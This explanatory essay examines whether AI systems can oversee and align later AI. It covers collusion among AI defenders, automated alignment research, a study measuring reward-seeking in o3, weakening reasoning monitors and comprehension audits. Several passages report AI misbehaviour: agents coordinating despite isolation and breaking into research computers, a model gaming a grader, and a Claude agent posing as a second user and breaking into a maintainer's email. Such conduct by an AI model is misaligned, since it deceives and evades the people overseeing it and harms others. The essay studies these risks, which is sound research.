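A good defence in one field doesn't make up for a bad one in another. Several safeguards against the same attack can cover each other's gaps, but an attacker who can choose between a computer attack and a disease will choose whichever the defenders handle worse. If the defences in five fields each have an independent 95% chance of holding, there is only a 77% chance that all five hold.

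### Would the defenders change sides?

Everything so far assumes that the weaker AI systems stay on the defenders' side. They might instead collude with other AI systems against the people who rely on some of them to watch the others. Hotz expects hostile AI systems to fight one another. But researchers at MIRI had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's source code. Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, replied that giving the other side his source code is the last thing he would do in a negotiation. Each system would also need proof that the code it received was the code the other was running.

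Even if Hotz is right, competition between AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems were working for them. Two enemy armies can destroy the town between them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if many people control AI systems that can improve themselves, the first to attack, after hiding and building up its strength, probably wins. AI systems that couldn't make reliable agreements would have more reason to attack first.

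Drexler, the engineer behind molecular nanotechnology, wants people to arrange the competition deliberately. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that some AI systems suggest plans and others look for faults, while people choose. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan and monitor the work. Cold Takes compares a similar idea to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. If the candidates criticise one another, the child only has to check basic facts. Drexler lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

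| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The plot can go ahead | The plot fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that others can observe | Made once, with little for others to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all the systems | Not shared |

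Suppose a plot needs all of 20 AI systems, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is only 12%. But if the 20 systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Adding more copies of one model therefore gives hardly any protection, so a company that uses its own model for every role loses most of the protection Drexler describes.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in July 2026, even though the company had meant to isolate them. Drexler says that similar histories make collusion easier, and agents from one company are likely to have similar histories, so this doesn't refute him. But it shows that developers can't assume they have limited communication between agents just because they intended to.

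Drexler's list leaves out another difficulty with collusion, which is that people may be able to exploit whatever helps AI systems find and trust one another. If one AI tries to recruit others by email, a person can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Each system would then have to consider whether an invitation was a test. A superintelligence might become very good at telling people from AI systems, but the weaker systems it wanted to recruit might not.

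Drexler's conditions are easiest to meet when AI systems only answer questions, because people can give each system one question at a time and stop it from remembering the last. Defending a power grid this way is harder because the defending systems would need to warn one another within seconds, remember earlier attacks and sometimes act before a person could approve. This would give them more opportunity to collude. People could keep some systems separate to audit the others, but an audit that finished after an attack would be too late to stop it, so people would have to trust at least some of the defending systems.

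## Can each generation of AI make the next one safe?

People can rely on AI defenders only if they know how to make AI trustworthy, and human researchers may not work that out before much stronger systems arrive. Several laboratories therefore want AI to do much of the research on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. The plan has four steps:

1. People train an AI that is about as good as a top safety researcher and that they have reason to trust.
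2. Many copies of it look for better ways to train, test and monitor AI.
3. People check the results, with help from other AI systems.
4. The developer uses the results to build a somewhat stronger AI, which does the next round of research.

In nested oversight, each model only has to monitor the next one. If each generation has to make the next one safe, it also has to discover how to do so. This is harder, but the discoveries can stay useful after the system that made them is obsolete.

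### From amplification to automated researchers

An early version of the idea was iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI assistant and combining the answers. The developer then trains a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The person can use copies of the new assistant to take on a harder question, and the process repeats.

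Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time, and the first assistant learns to do the same. The person splits a list of four numbers between two copies of that assistant and adds their answers, and the second assistant learns to add all four itself. Each round doubles the length of the list, so the tenth assistant can add 1,024 numbers, although the person still adds only two at a time.

Mistakes build up in the same way. If each new assistant makes a fresh mistake once in 1,000 answers and also repeats any mistakes made by the copies it learned from, the tenth one is right only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). Some questions may be impossible to split into smaller tasks. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge a new piece of string theory, however small the tasks they received.

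In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence. The team announced, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, "Our goal is to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." It planned to run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power and align superintelligence step by step. *IIIc. Superalignment*, from Situational Awareness and written by a researcher who had worked with the team, admits that existing methods won't scale to superhuman AI. But its author expected people to muddle through, partly because so much of the easy experimental work had yet to be done.

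OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Work on the plan continued after Leike moved to Anthropic. He worked on the April 2026 experiment in which Wen and colleagues had copies of Claude research weak-to-strong training.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announces that it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants it to work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself and remains aligned.

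Anthropic has started on a narrower version. In August 2026 it argued that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. It had Claude train other models, without human help, to score better on public tests for common alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This is about the easiest kind of safety research to automate, because test scores are quick to measure and don't depend on human judgement.

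### Carlsmith's window

In two essays from 2025, Carlsmith defends the general plan and goes through the ways it could fail. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can safely use speeds up the research that makes stronger AI safe. The second loop has to outpace the first or slow it down. If AI did the capability research while safety research still depended on humans, who are slow and scarce, he thinks people would probably soon have systems they couldn't control.

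The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but can't overpower people, given the precautions they have taken. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, make this period last longer, and AI can help provide that security. If a developer can slow down only once, Carlsmith suggests doing it during this period. Before then the AI can't help much, and afterwards people would depend on the AI choosing not to take over.

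He grants that the window might not exist, because AI could become dangerous before it becomes useful for safety research, or that it might last only weeks if progress is very fast. He also grants that people have good reason to distrust a company that develops AI quickly and promises to slow down at the last moment. A commenter added that each developer has its own window and that everyone's survival depends on all of them, since one careful company could use its window well while another didn't use its own.

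OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is a small test of whether a developer will slow down. The company slowed its most worrying project, but its total research hardly slowed. After its agents broke into its own research computers in July, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing for experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI reports that researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving computing to other models.

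Carlsmith's best argument for the plan is that an AI that does safety research as well as top human experts should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence. If people could eventually align a superintelligence without AI help, they could therefore build the automated researcher first and have it help with the rest. The argument is sound as long as people have the time and do the work carefully, but it leaves open whether they could align either one.

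### Research that people can test

How much the automated researchers can safely do depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of safety research:

- **Empirical research** makes claims that experiments can test. If an AI proposes a training method that makes models lie less, other researchers can use the method on a new model, ask it questions it knows the answers to and count the lies.
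- **Conceptual research** makes claims that people can only think and argue about. An example is an argument that an AI which accepts correction today will still accept it once it is powerful enough to refuse. Nobody can run that test safely in advance.

Carlsmith separates empirical from conceptual research by how people check the work. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as empirical, though it was highly conceptual in the ordinary sense, because it made predictions that astronomers could test. He counts the original papers on debate and iterated amplification as conceptual because nobody could try the methods properly with the AI of 2018. Research can also move from one group to the other, as work on debate did when language models became good enough to argue.

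Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about empirical research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in predicting the future, where experts disagree for decades. He therefore wants to automate empirical research first. Automated researchers would run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking, such as debate and reading a model's internal workings, and people would use the best of these methods to judge conceptual research.

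The step from one kind to the other is the weakest part of his proposal. Researchers can score a checking method only on questions with known answers, as in the experiments on weak overseers, and conceptual questions seldom have known answers. An experiment on today's models may also reveal little about a system that could take over, because that system's situation would differ from that of any system people had tested.

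Carlsmith also considers whether the AI helpers might be secretly working for their own ends. They might not be doing so, particularly if they resemble today's models, or people might be able to detect and prevent this. As a last resort, people could use untrustworthy AI only for research they can check very thoroughly. He says this idea should scare us, and that we should first look for another plan.

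### Why checking might fall behind

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI will speed up capability research long before it can do much for safety. Someone who wants faster code or a better chip can easily specify the goal and measure the result, as with AlphaEvolve's designs for Google. Nobody has a similar measure for whether a superintelligence would be safe.

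Carlsmith answers that capability research, biology and product design also involve fuzzy judgements, such as which experiments to run and what the results mean. Companies will want AI to do this work, so they will pay for better ways to check it, and safety researchers can use the same methods. This is reassuring only if the methods are developed early enough. A biologist can also usually survive finding out years later that a result was wrong, which may not be true of a mistake in AI safety.

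A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* agreed with its conclusion but thought most of its arguments missed the strongest version of the plan. They thought the main problem was how much expert labour it takes to check the AI's work. AI is already good at hiding errors in plausible work, and the commenter found that checking a language model's mathematical proofs often took longer than working without it. They guessed that AI was unlikely to make safety research more than three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that is the limit if checking takes a third of the time the research used to take.

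The speed-up matters a lot if the window is short. In a six-month window, research at ten times the normal speed would produce five years of progress, but research at three times the speed would produce only eighteen months. Another commenter expected new tools to find hidden mistakes much faster. One candidate is a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal signals for signs that the model is making something up. If that works, the threefold limit on the speed-up could rise considerably, at least for errors the AI isn't trying to hide.

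### Would the helper have to be superhuman?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with some of the work, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But they say this wouldn't be enough, because people could see that an AI was plotting to take over and still not know how to build one that wasn't. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* summarises their book as arguing that only a superhuman AI could solve the whole problem, and that such an AI would already be too dangerous to trust.

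*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the helper need not be superhuman. It suggests first building AI agents that resemble the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then having them solve the remaining problems. Thousands of such agents working quickly might do a century of human research in a year.

Who is right depends on what kind of problem alignment is. The sceptical essay compares it to digging at a site where nobody knows what is underground. Extra workers will finish the job if it is all sand, but if there is bedrock under the sand, they will clear the surface quickly and then stop. The essay predicts bedrock, in the form of deep questions about what goals and agents are. Carlsmith replies that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research that experiments or mathematics could check. That is true, but they also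 learned a lot from rockets that exploded, and people might not get to learn from a failure with a superintelligence.

Other critics take no view on any of this, but argue that there are good reasons to expect trouble even if nobody can point to the step that will fail. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and companies that plan to hand it to AI seem to doubt that people can solve it in time. They plan to use a method that nobody has ever used on a comparable problem, and failure could be permanent. Engineers who don't know how hard a task is usually underestimate it, and new methods usually work less well at first than their inventors hope.

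Some supporters of the plan answer that a less careful company would otherwise get there first, which may justify a company's decision but is no reason to expect the plan to work. Carlsmith gives a better answer by comparing the plan with the alternatives. Without help from AI, people would need either an easy problem or a long pause. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares favoured making humans smarter first and letting them solve alignment, which he thinks would probably need a pause of many years. He still considers slowing down extremely important, because rushed safety research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. The objection therefore counts heavily against using the plan as a reason to go faster, but much less against using AI for safety research during a slowdown.

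### A model that chose an even number

Whatever method people use, they need AI helpers that try to do the job well. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program, a person or another AI) scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do either what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

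In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published a way to measure the difference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe how they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The documents for the first copy implied that graders reward one style of computer code and that users prefer another. Those for the second copy implied the reverse. The team then had both copies write code and calculated

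grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points, meaning that the model followed the grader over the user. A model that mostly followed the user would have a negative gap. The team also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European regulation.

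Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the choice was between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero and changed much less. So the training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

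The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The team had led the model to believe that the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task. Which belief it held made little difference to the early version's behavior, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on it.

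The team tested the measurement on a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on its tasks. The gap on one coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. A second cheating model changed far less, which is consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

In the clearest example, the researchers asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but left in view a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

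OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training may reduce the effect. But a tendency that grows during capability training is a problem for automated safety research. Suppose an automated researcher tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the one that gives the best score for honesty. That method might make the model more honest or just better at detecting when someone is grading its honesty, and the score would be the same. Researchers could measure the grader gap as a second check, but they would then have to keep the automated researcher from optimising against that too.

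Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns in *An Alien Mind* that the company's main way of monitoring its models is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reads the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, and it has tried not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the models have no reason to hide anything. But models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at controlling what they write, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks no laboratory understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

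### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the true risk was lower because governments might step in.

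On a podcast a few days later, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These numbers are consistent, since a 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year. But they are one expert's judgement, and no data could support such precise estimates.

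His reasons matter more than the numbers. One is that training rewards a high score instead of real help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example from a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is only one case, but an automated researcher that treated its human checkers this way would defeat the third step of the plan. Another of his reasons, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), is that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

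Christiano told Patel, the podcast's host, that a once hypothetical risk was now severe, even over the next six to twelve months. According to Patel, he thinks better grading will work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He still hopes that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. So after eight years of work on this plan, he still expects to need it and thinks it could easily fail.

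He wants the laboratories to stop improving their methods until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that saw its AI going wrong might not dare to pause, because someone else could already have stolen a copy. The length of Carlsmith's window may therefore depend on security as well as alignment.

### Can people still follow the research?

The plan also needs people who understand what the AI has done. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a human in its research organisation. People there still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. But each researcher would have to spend every workday reviewing three days of the agents' work for people to read all of it closely.

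Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm people long before any of it is too advanced for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review per line had fallen. Companies may review their private code differently.

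Scalable oversight should help with this, but Bodkin and colleagues write that there is "no documented case" of a leading laboratory using its protocols in production. They were reviewing earlier research and didn't survey the laboratories, which may use such methods without publishing them. Companies do use AI to grade AI. Pachocki writes that AI usually does the scoring in OpenAI's alignment training. That is much simpler than a debate between two strong models or a chain of overseers, and it lacks the guarantees that researchers have proved for some kinds of debate.

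Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, and question the team behind it for up to about 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer the questions. For every important part of the work, at least one person has to explain how it works and why the team did it that way. Nobody has to explain what goes on inside the model, since no one in the industry can. If the team fails, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team understands it, and repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

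The auditors don't need to examine everything to discover that understanding has collapsed. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects fail, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If 5% fail, the same chance of finding one takes 90 audits. Relatively few audits can therefore show whether a laboratory has lost track of its own research, and a company could start tomorrow with its own staff as auditors.

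Random audits would be much worse at catching sabotage. If an AI had tampered with one project in a thousand, 17 random audits would include that project less than 2% of the time. Even if they did include it, the project's team might pass the audit, because people can explain a design correctly and still miss a flaw that a better designer has hidden in it. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing the projects that matter most, such as the training method for the next generation of AI.
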